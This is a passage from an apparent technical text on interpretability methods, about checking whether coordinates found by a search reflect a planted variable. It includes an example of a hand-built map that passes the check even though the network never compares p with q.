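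Principal angles only apply to flat subspaces, so we would need a new way to compare what the search found with what was planted. One option is to keep the planted variable fixed, vary everything else, and see whether the coordinates assigned to the variable change. In the digit code, the correct coordinate is 3 for both 3.2 and 3.7. In the false match with the equality check, y₁ is 0 for (0, 0) and 3 for (1, 1), although p equals q in both, so the coordinate depends on more than the variable it is supposed to represent.

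This check misses some false matches. The hand-built map for the same network, described in the discussion of the theorem, has one coordinate that records only whether p equals q and another that holds the rest of the input. This map passes the check perfectly, even though the network never compares p with q.
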